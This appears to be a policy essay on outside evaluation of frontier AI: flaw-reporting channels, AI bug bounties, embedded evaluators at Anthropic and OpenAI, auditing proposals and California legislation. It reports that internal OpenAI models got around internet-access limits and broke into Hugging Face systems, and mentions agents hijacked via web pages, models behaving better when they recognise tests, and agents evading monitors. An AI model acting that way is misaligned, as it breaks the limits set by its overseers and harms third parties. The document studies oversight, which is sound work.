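FLARE-AI launched as a demonstration on 1 July 2026. It could then deliver reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them, although Zhu and colleagues were working to connect others. No one appears to have published figures since then on how many people have used it or how many flaws have been fixed as a result.

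### CERT/CC and the incident databases

One of the connections is to CERT/CC, whose parent institute at Carnegie Mellon set up an AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) in 2023. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* (2024) describes the team as the first of its kind. According to Carnegie Mellon University, a FLARE-AI report can go into VINCE, CERT/CC's online system for coordinating responses to software vulnerabilities. Staff from CERT/CC and AISIRT review the report and, if they think it is justified, contact the affected developers and the companies that build on their models.

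This would suit the researcher with the hijacked agents, who can't test every product herself. It would be less help to someone who finds that a hiring model ranks women below equally qualified men, because CERT/CC's form is for vulnerabilities and its staff specialise in security.

*Mind the Gap* (2024), a paper on reporting AI security flaws, argues that adapting existing procedures to AI is "doomed to fail". It lists several unsolved problems, including who owns a vulnerability, which is hard to settle when a developer, an app maker and a clinic could each fix part of the same flaw. But "doomed" is too strong for cases like the hijacked agents, where a coordinator can at least tell everyone involved and ask each what they can do.

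Flaws unrelated to security are more likely to end up in an incident database. Piao and colleagues compared companies' disclosure policies with 359 research papers and 1,130 cases from the AI Incident Database. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025), another version of their study, reports that companies and academics mostly deal with technical vulnerabilities, while most public incidents concern harmful content. Reporting channels backed by engineers therefore seem to cover only a minority of the problems that reach the public.

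The databases can reveal patterns that no single report would show. According to TIME, an analysis found that incident reports about malicious use of AI, especially for scams and disinformation, had risen eightfold since 2022, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025. These trends partly reflect what journalists choose to write about, since AIID takes its cases from the news. They also depend on what counts as an incident. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* includes events that could have caused harm but didn't, which newspapers rarely cover.

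If a chatbot's biography of a woman includes an invented criminal record, she needs the developer to see her report. Adding the report to a database won't fix the error, and the developer may never look there. The entry mainly helps other people discover that the same thing has happened to them.

### What AI bounties pay for

A researcher who wants to be paid has fewer choices. This table shows the main AI programmes of 2026, with OpenAI's security bounty for comparison.

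| Programme | What it rewards | Highest payment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | Conventional security vulnerabilities | $172,000, including bonuses |
| OpenAI safety bounty | Hijacked agents, harmful actions by agents, leaks of company secrets, ways around account controls | $7,500 |
| OpenAI bio bounty (April–June round) | A universal jailbreak that answers a set of biosafety questions | $25,000 |
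| Anthropic model safety bounty | New universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed biological threat information | $35,000 |
| Google AI bounty | Harmful actions by AI products, leaks of users' data, theft of models | $20,000 |

The figure for OpenAI's security bounty, which is for exceptional, critical findings, comes from *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). The figure for the safety bounty dates from its launch in March and comes from SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. To earn the full $7,500, a researcher must report a severe, consistently reproducible problem and recommend clear steps to fix it.

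One maximum is about 23 times the other. Some of that gap is reasonable, since a critical security hole could expose millions of accounts. But a skilled person deciding how to spend a month would probably look for security holes.

Payments for safety flaws may be much smaller than the maximum. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an undated forum post apparently from spring 2026, reports that OpenAI's safety programme had rewarded only six vulnerabilities. The average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust, but also suggests that few people may have known about the programme or that OpenAI may have been judging reports strictly. Outsiders can't tell which is right, because OpenAI doesn't publish the reports it accepts and rejects.

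OpenAI's safety bounty will pay for ways to evade its account suspensions and bans, so a researcher might earn a reward for reporting a technique that could get someone else banned again.

The programmes for biological jailbreaks pay more but accept fewer people. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which ran from April to June, offered $25,000 to the first applicant whose single prompt got all five biosafety questions answered without triggering moderation. Anthropic's maximum payment is now more than double the $15,000 of its 2024 programme. Anthropic gives accepted participants free access to a model for testing and pays according to how detailed and accurate the answers are, using a private scoring guide.

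None of these programmes would clearly pay for a report of the invented criminal record. Google excludes invented facts, according to the forum post, and OpenAI would want evidence of direct harm and a specific remedy.

Bounties also discourage researchers from sharing transferable flaws. A participant in Anthropic's bounty programme may not disclose a jailbreak outside the programme without the company's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it. On a plain reading, she can't use FLARE-AI to warn Google about the same jailbreak. Longpre and colleagues don't explain whether a report sent through FLARE-AI would count as a bounty entry, so a researcher who wants the money has good reason to fill in the company's own form first.

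Programmes that cover several developers may handle such flaws better. Mozilla's 0DIN coordinates between the finder and the affected companies. Gray Swan opened a contest in October with $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak leading developers' models, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). However, contests run for a limited time, and people may find flaws after they end.

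### Who should check the reports?

A form that sends a good report to a dozen organisations can also send them a bad one. If each organisation spends half an hour establishing that the report is nonsense, together they lose six hours to something the reporter typed in a few minutes. Longpre and colleagues finished their consultation in August 2025, before curl closed its bounty and Google suspended rewards for open-source flaws because of the volume of reports.

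Organisations that handle vulnerability reports remain under pressure. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) describes how GitHub split its bounty into public and private schemes in July. At a forum that month, participants told the CVE Program (2026) that the larger number of reports was adding work at every stage, from checking to repair. They stressed that more vulnerabilities don't necessarily mean more risk, so organisations need to consider whether anyone could exploit each one in practice. Many of the new reports are valid. In *AI Security Findings Are Growing Faster Than Teams Can Fix Them* (Bozdemir, 2025), HackerOne, which sells help with handling such reports, counted 210% more valid reports of AI vulnerabilities than a year earlier.

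Security researchers in the FLARE-AI consultation expected a related problem with jailbreaks. People can submit the same attack many times with small changes to the prompt, and software that looks for identical text won't recognise the duplicates. The researchers suggested comparing the meaning of reports instead.

It would make sense for one coordinator to check each report of a transferable flaw and send the confirmed version to everyone affected. That would spare most recipients the work of checking it and give small developers a report they could trust. Checking first would also delay the warning, so reports of flaws that attackers are already using should go to everyone affected immediately. CERT/CC is the obvious candidate to coordinate reports of security flaws, but it doesn't take every case and may not have enough staff. No comparable organisation exists for reports of bias or dangerous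 advice.

### How should severity be scored?

FLARE-AI asks the reporter to rate a flaw's severity separately for the individual and for society. Academics had pointed out that some flaws look minor in a single conversation but are serious on a large scale. Their example was sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. One flattering answer does little damage, but millions of them might change how people make decisions.

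Rating a flaw's harm to one person separately from its effect on society is better than giving it a single rating, but both ratings are still the reporter's opinion. If a model invents a criminal record in someone's biography, the reporter may be able to judge how badly that would hurt the person. She can't know how many people ask for biographies, which she would need to know to rate the effect on society. The developer has that figure, but it also has an interest in a low rating. A fair method would take the harm per case from the reporter's evidence and the number of cases from the developer's records, and have someone independent combine them.

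Shared standards could eventually help with the format of reports, though not with judgements of this kind. Longpre and colleagues report that the standards bodies ISO and ETSI are both developing standards in this area. The ISO project, ISO/IEC AWI 25870, deals with reporting AI incidents. It is still an approved work item (AWI), an early stage, so companies can't follow it yet. Its title suggests that it may not cover flaws that have caused no harm, which are the kind most evaluators find. Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI so that others can replace its categories once a standard is available.

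### Publishing without a reliable fix

The 90-day custom gives a software vendor time to finish a patch. If nobody knows how to fix a flaw completely, as with prompt injection, a deadline can still give developers time to limit the damage. Each company in the hijacked agents example could use that time to restrict what its agent can do after reading an unfamiliar page and to write a warning for customers.

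The three companies will probably need different amounts of time, as software vendors do, and waiting for all of them would let the slowest control the publication date. A coordinator could set one date for all three at the start and extend it only if a company shows progress on a specific defence.

When she publishes, she could tell users that a web page can hijack these agents, how often this happened in her tests and which permissions to turn off. She could withhold the hidden instruction while it still works. Similarly, under the plan for FLARE-AI, incident databases would receive public information and developers would receive the full technical details. The invented criminal records don't require this caution, so a researcher could publish all her evidence except the names once the developer has had a reasonable time to respond.

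FLARE-AI records the reporter's plans and leaves publishing the report to her and the recipients. This avoids putting another gatekeeper between researchers and the public, but it means nobody is responsible for making sure a report is published.

### Storing unfixed flaws

A collection of working attacks on the main AI models would be valuable to criminals and hostile governments. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports. It is also designed to encrypt reports in transit and automatically scan free text for personal information.

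However, the recipients keep copies. If 12 organisations each have an independent 1% chance of leaking a report before anyone fixes the flaw, the chance that at least one leaks it is about 11%. A reporter should therefore send the working prompt only to organisations that can fix the flaw or need to reproduce it, and send everyone else a summary.

Having no central record also makes duplicate reports harder to spot. If ten people who don't know each other each tell a different organisation that a model invented a criminal record for someone, nobody may notice that they have found the same flaw. A central index could list the model, the type of flaw, the date and the recipients of each report, but leave out the prompts. It would show duplicates and unanswered reports, and would be much less useful to a thief than a full record.

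### Who pays?

Developers pay bounties for reports about their own products. Coordination is harder to fund because every affected developer benefits from a confirmed report whether or not it contributed. The CVE list depends on a single sponsor, CISA, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Lindsey Cerkovnik, who leads CISA's vulnerability coordination work, said in April that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic should be better represented in the programme.

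Zhu and colleagues don't explain who will pay to run FLARE-AI once it is more than a demonstration. Sending files costs little, so the main expense would be skilled people to check reports, try an attack on several models and contact companies that don't reply. Large developers could reasonably pay for much of this, because their products create the work. The coordinator would then need a budget guaranteed for several years, so that a company could not threaten to withdraw its money over an unwelcome report.

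## How do invited evaluators get access and stay independent?

In 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally got around the limits on their internet access and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to show what ordinary testing misses. The models were internal, so nobody with an ordinary account could have tested them beforehand.

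A safe harbour doesn't require a developer to share an unreleased model, open its records or let its engineers answer questions. Evaluators who need these things must be invited by the company they will evaluate.

### Why work inside a developer?

Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A developer's staff may use a model long before its release, and the model could do serious damage in that time. Safety also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every copy of the model and how staff respond to alarms. Models may also recognise a test and behave better than usual.

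OpenAI has supported independent tests of unfinished models since GPT-4, and the GPT-5 tests covered deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks. But Charnock and colleagues say most outside testers still access a model through an API. These testers can see how the model answers a prompt, but not whether anyone at the company reads the alarms.

Embedded assessors usually work on site, as inspectors already do in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

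METR carried out the first embedded assessment of an AI developer in March 2026, according to Charnock and colleagues. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities Anthropic had not known about. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

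Working inside a company makes an evaluator dependent on it. She relies on the company to tell her which records exist, and nobody else can give her the ones she needs. If she annoys the company, it may not invite her back, whereas an independent researcher who annoys one developer can test another developer's product.

### METR's team at Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators continuing access, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that METR's team had started receiving "employee-like access". Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

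Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive information from their reports but can't veto publication, as Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

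Anthropic made this arrangement because it can't publish everything that bears on safety. Some of the information would help criminals, and some, such as details of its computing and training, is commercially sensitive. METR can examine that material and publish its conclusions with as much of the evidence as possible.

Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a specialist in biological risks, and Accenture, a consulting firm, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. These evaluators get less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic says evaluators should be experts who hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. METR's team only partly meets the operational condition, because its members need Anthropic's building, computers and permission to do this work.

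METR had already criticised Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report that covered whether its models could automate research. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, partly because of a staff survey. METR found that the survey was too small, its questions were too coarse and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because other evidence had since appeared, including METR's own tests. Anthropic planned to revise the report, so METR published its original review next to an updated one and advised people to read the original.

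### What Anthropic removed

METR's next large assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had no veto but could redact any non-public information. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

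METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know that they are taking much of the report on trust. This matters more than usual because, as METR explains, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts cannot see that evidence, and they might have reached a different conclusion from it.

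Access did let METR compare Anthropic's public and confidential statements, as Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a confidential version, it gave a central estimate just under two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

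The public statement was not false, and Anthropic thought its private estimate was more likely too high than too low. But a reader would have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean the company was some way from that point. Someone with an ordinary account could not have discovered the private estimate, no matter how strong their legal protection was.

On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

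### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, two months after Sam Altman promised employee-level access. The four are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a non-profit that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (a company that analyses models' internal workings).

| Evaluator and host | What it examines | Access | Publication |
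|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and safety practices | Six staff in the offices, with internal tools | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data and employees | Two reports, subject to redactions and a special rule on what employees say |
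| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful attempts | Saved versions of the model, its outputs and monitoring records from that run | Independent, but OpenAI can redact and ask for a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; a handful of models and selected tests | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI can redact and ban results on internal-only models |
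| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Its researchers work with OpenAI's | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of its access in unusual detail. Transluce's staff will start in early December and can read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI must approve each person and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

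Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and desks. Transluce therefore has no fee to protect by softening its findings, but it still hopes to do a fuller assessment with OpenAI after the pilot. The two organisations intend to do this in early 2027 and have not settled the details.

The strictest term applies to models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will examine at least one but can't publish any results about it. Internal models broke into Hugging Face, so their behavior is one of the best reasons to embed evaluators, but the public report can't include what Transluce finds about it. Transluce will give its complete report, including these findings, to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can also hear disputes over access and redactions.

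Evaluators may also have to delay publication. In September OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors, including one that the company should have time to fix problems before a report appears (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The November agreements include "responsible disclosure periods". A delay makes sense if a report explains how an agent can evade a monitor that OpenAI still relies on, but less sense if it finds that managers ignored a warning, because publishing that would not help an attacker.

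### What an employee tells an assessor

Suppose an engineer at OpenAI tells an Apollo assessor that her managers knew the bomb-story jailbreak worked and released the model anyway. According to NPR, if OpenAI has not approved the engineer for such conversations, the assessor has to involve the company before discussing the claim in depth. This may discourage engineers from sharing awkward information.

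If the conversation goes ahead, the assessor still can't publish what the engineer tells him on her word alone. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which let it publish information from employee discussions only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The assessor might find a dated test report that proves the managers knew. If he can't, he asks OpenAI for confirmation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't repeat the engineer's account.

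This rule lets OpenAI keep a true account out of the report by refusing to confirm it. Readers would learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. There is a reasonable case for the rule, because employees can be wrong about what their managers knew, and a company should be able to correct a rumour before it is published as a finding. But a fairer rule would let Apollo publish an account that two employees had given separately, with OpenAI's denial beside it.

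OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. That condition helps, but much unfavourable evidence inside a company is also confidential, so OpenAI will often have a legitimate reason to ask for its removal.

### Is this "employee-like" access?

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack, where they might have learned what staff were worried about. She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

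Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside evaluators of the Hugging Face break-in, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak had direct knowledge of how such an assessment works, but he also had a grievance, because OpenAI had recently fired him and two other safety employees.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary pilots and considers the evaluators credible, but says the terms do not meet Altman's commitment.

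Limits on access may affect an evaluation's results. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's four-month pilot. As a result, Apollo might be unable to establish whether the models can act against users or whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Apollo could say so publicly because it had kept the right to describe its working conditions.

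### Terms for a stronger assessment

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, propose terms that would give evaluators more power. They say an evaluator should have the same access as an employee who does similar risk assessments, or as a senior alignment researcher (someone who studies whether models pursue the goals their developers intend). The company should grant any further request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share with the evaluator. Under Transluce's agreement, access is at OpenAI's discretion.

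They also want assessments to run continuously, because a developer may change its models and monitoring every few weeks. A serious incident should lead to a separate investigation. At a minimum, evaluators would examine whether the company's monitors detect harmful behaviour by its agents, whether the agents can get past the restrictions on them, and whether models behave as intended throughout their development. OpenAI's pilots cover parts of this work, but they divide it among several organisations and most have an end date.

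Under the proposal, evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer would see it first and could remove narrowly defined sensitive information. The evaluator would keep control of the text and state whether any redaction affected the conclusions. METR had a similar right to describe Anthropic's redactions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. A narrower definition might have let readers see more of the evidence.

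A report achieves little if nobody at the company has to answer it. Charnock and colleagues propose making one senior employee responsible for publishing a response that lists the recommendations the company accepts and a plan for carrying them out. If a serious problem remained, the evaluator could go to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. If these routes failed, the evaluator could eventually go to a government agency.

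Legal protection is another term to settle in advance. An embedded evaluator has less reason than an independent researcher to fear a claim for unauthorised access, since she has permission to be there. Her main legal risk is the confidentiality agreement. Nearly everything she learns is secret, so a company that dislikes her report could argue she revealed too much. A contract could prevent this by stating that a report does not breach confidentiality once it has gone through the agreed redaction process. It could also forbid the company from ending the assessment over an unwelcome finding.

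Developers also want legal protection, because they worry that an evaluator will find misconduct that leads to lawsuits or bad publicity. The proposal recommends agreeing in advance how to handle a legal demand for the evaluator's information. This is sensible, but the agreement shouldn't become a way to hide misconduct. If no court could obtain an embedded evaluator's notes, a company could use the evaluator's presence to keep evidence from people it had harmed.

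Embedded assessments also take up engineers' time and expose trade secrets. The paper suggests standard contracts, background checks, limits on what evaluators can take out of the building, and a waiting period before they can work for a competitor. The waiting period could make it harder to recruit good evaluators, because their most likely next employer is another AI developer.

### Financial audit as a model

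Investors can't check a company's accounts for themselves, so they rely on the published opinion of an auditor who has seen its confidential records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for the most advanced AI developers. Auditors would check whether a company's statements about safety and security are true, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

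The audit would cover the whole company, including its computers, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. It would look at deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by models, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. By comparison, each of OpenAI's pilots examines a small part of one company's work.

Four "AI Assurance Levels" would tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

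| Level | What the audit can support | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Conclusions mainly about one system, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | The best existing practice, and the proposed baseline |
| AAL-2 | Broader conclusions about the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | The near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
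| AAL-3 | Conclusions that take fewer of the company's assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | A finding that the company has not deceived the auditor in any significant way | Not yet feasible |

The levels matter because, for example, a developer might claim that it monitors everything its internal agents do. At the lowest level, an auditor might read a description of the monitoring system and test the examples that the developer supplies. At the next level, she might choose her own sample from the records and interview the staff who respond to alarms. To reach the highest level, she would have to rule out that the developer was running other agents and had kept them out of the records, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.

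Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire. An AI developer can change a model the day after an audit, whereas a company's accounts describe a year that has ended. Each report would state the conditions under which it remains valid, and would lapse when any of them no longer held. If the developer in the example replaced its monitoring system, the auditor's conclusion about the old one would lapse.

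Financial auditors have also faced conflicts of interest. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for other work. Enron's accounts turned out to be fraudulent, and Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board sets standards for the firms that audit public companies, inspects their work and can punish them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees the board and must approve its rules.

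Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. This non-profit could take away an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. They hope this structure would combine public authority with the speed to keep up with the industry. Until it exists, they want companies, charities, investors and insurers to pay for independent checks on the quality of audits.

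The comparison with finance is limited because AI evaluators have no settled rules for how well a model must behave, or how many trials are enough to show it. Accountants have detailed rules for what counts as revenue or debt, so an inspector can tell whether an auditor applied them properly. An oversight board for AI evaluators could check that an evaluator was independent, kept good records and followed her stated method, but it would have more trouble deciding whether her conclusion was right.

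The Center for Democracy and Technology fears that an audit certificate could also protect companies more than the public. This could happen if customers took the certificate to mean that a product was safe when the auditor had examined only the company's defences against theft. The assurance levels and expiry conditions partly answer this objection because they show an audit's limits, but they would not help people who see only the word "audited" in an advertisement.

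The proposal has nearly 50 authors, including staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could expect more work if companies adopted it. But the plan includes a body that could discipline those organisations, which makes it look less self-serving. Each author does not necessarily agree with every claim.

### Are the evaluators independent enough?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, objects to comparing METR to a bank supervisor. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that the company can't take away. Anthropic let METR in voluntarily and could change its mind, whereas a bank can't tell its regulator to leave.

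METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. It works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks that many of these people would have to withdraw if they were financial auditors, who can't normally audit people they have lived with or dated.

METR's record is some evidence that an invited evaluator can stay independent. METR said publicly that Anthropic's February report did not support its own conclusion, and in November it said that the company might have crossed one of its warning thresholds. An evaluator that wanted only to please its host would have left out both findings. METR also agreed each time that the risk of catastrophe was low. That may have been true, but readers can't rule out that friendship made METR more willing to believe it, especially when they can't see most of the evidence.

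The objection about authority remains, because Anthropic could reduce METR's access after a critical report and METR could respond only by telling the public. That would embarrass a company that had promised continuing access, but a law would be a stronger restraint. A fixed-term contract with a penalty for ending it early could provide some protection. Legislators could go further by requiring access, though this raises the question of who chooses the auditor.

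Goodfire's researchers will help OpenAI find and repair faults during training, and OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings. Mowshowitz says this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence. Still, Goodfire would be judging its own work if it later assessed the safety of a model it had helped repair. United States law bars financial auditors from providing many other services to the companies they audit, partly for this reason.

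Personal ties are harder to regulate than payments or shares. Relatively few people know how to test the most advanced models, and many of them have worked together or share concerns about the technology. Some critics will suspect these evaluators of protecting friends at the companies, and others will suspect them of exaggerating dangers they already believed in. A company could reduce both suspicions by inviting several evaluators with different backgrounds and letting them examine the same evidence. OpenAI has invited four but given each a different task, so their reports will not show whether they would have disagreed about the same evidence.

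Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. If a second team can repeat a test and get the same result, readers have less reason to worry about the first team's personal connections.

### Who holds evaluators to account?

An evaluator can be careless, biased or poorly secured. Developers have an interest in pointing out these faults, so the public needs someone more neutral to do it. Most checks on evaluators are currently voluntary.

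OpenAI's agreements include rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on "cool off periods". Brundage and colleagues would make financial disclosure compulsory and require a waiting period both before an auditor joins a developer and before a developer's employee audits it. These waiting periods are meant to stop an auditor from going easy on a company she hopes to work for, whereas the one that Charnock and colleagues suggest is meant to protect the company's secrets.

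Evaluators could also be required to rotate. In the United States, the partner in charge of auditing a public company must hand the job to someone else after five years. An AI evaluator might need to move much sooner, because she works every day beside the people she is judging. But evaluators need time to learn how a developer's systems work, and that knowledge helps them investigate incidents quickly. One compromise would be to replace part of the team each year.

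Developers could also try to choose the most lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to make this harder, and they call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. For example, every developer could pay into a shared fund, and an independent body could assign the auditors and pay them from it. A developer then couldn't withhold payment after an unwelcome report, though it could still be slow to provide records.

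Published methods let other people find mistakes. Transluce will describe its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group that sets minimum conditions for third-party evaluations. Companies should have a chance to correct factual errors before a report appears, but they can also use it to press for gentler wording. METR published both versions of its May review, so readers can see what it changed after hearing from Anthropic.

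Evaluators also have to protect developers' secrets. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its own systems. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally exposed. METR and its security consultants believe that nobody obtained sensitive information, but METR treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. An evaluator that works for several developers is an attractive target because one successful attack could reveal secrets from all of them. This risk is a reason to keep the most sensitive material on the developer's premises, even though that makes evaluators more dependent on the developer.

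Accreditation would help customers and governments recognise competent auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest different grades and specialities, so that an organisation could qualify to assess biological risks without being an expert on computer security. Strict requirements might leave the work to a few large firms. They would also do harm if developers began to demand accreditation from everyone who tests a model. It is reasonable to expect more of an auditor than of the researcher who finds invented criminal records through an ordinary account, because readers can check the researcher's published evidence but may never see the evidence behind the auditor's judgement.

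The same difference affects legal protection. Brundage and colleagues support "targeted" safe harbours for both good-faith research and auditing, provided that auditors follow established best practices. They also want to avoid a liability gap. For example, an auditor might approve a monitoring system without testing it, and an agent might then escape and steal a customer's files. If the law protected the auditor for acting in good faith and the developer for passing an audit, the customer would have nobody to sue.

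Good faith is too weak a condition for protecting auditors, because a careless auditor may be sincere. An auditor should lose her legal protection if she skips tests that a competent auditor would have run, but keep it if she did the work properly and the company hid the relevant records, or if she reported that a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic had refused her the access she needed. This rule would be hard to apply until the profession agrees on which tests a competent auditor runs. Unlimited liability could drive out small non-profits, which could not pay for the damage a large AI system might cause. Compulsory insurance with a cap on damages would keep some of them operating, but people with losses above the cap would need to recover the rest from the developer.

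## What do new laws and bills say about outside evaluation?

Anthropic and OpenAI give evaluators access voluntarily and could reduce it later, but a law could make access compulsory. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that policymakers increasingly rely on evaluators. Four questions help to compare the measures proposed so far: whether developers must have an outside evaluation, whether evaluators get the access they need, whether anything protects them from retaliation, and who sets the standards for their work.

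### California's report and SB 53

The June 2025 report by Bommasani and colleagues recommended safe harbours for third-party evaluators and protection for whistleblowers, so that the public could learn more than developers choose to disclose. It also supported a system for reporting harm that AI causes after its release, but took no position on any bill.

Newsom signed SB 53 that September, and it took effect in January 2026. The law covers developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones, and follows much of the report's advice on openness. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in testing each new model. Neither duty requires a developer to hire an evaluator, and a company that makes little use of outsiders can apparently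 comply by saying so. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

SB 53 protects only whistleblowers who are employees responsible for managing serious safety risks. The final law left out the safe harbour for outside evaluators. However, any member of the public, including outside evaluators, can report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

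### Private testing panels

State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, from 2025, would have let AI companies volunteer for certification by a private panel in return for protection from some legal risk, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight*. California's attorney general would have chosen the panels. A panel might have certified, for example, that a homework chatbot met a high standard of child safety. If the chatbot later harmed a child, its maker could have used the certificate in its defence.

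SB 813 was therefore a safe harbour for developers. It stalled in 2025, and its main backer, the non-profit Fathom, planned a revised version for 2026 with a different kind of legal protection. Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman told Axios that certifying bodies would appear whatever lawmakers did, and would work better if lawmakers set them specific targets.

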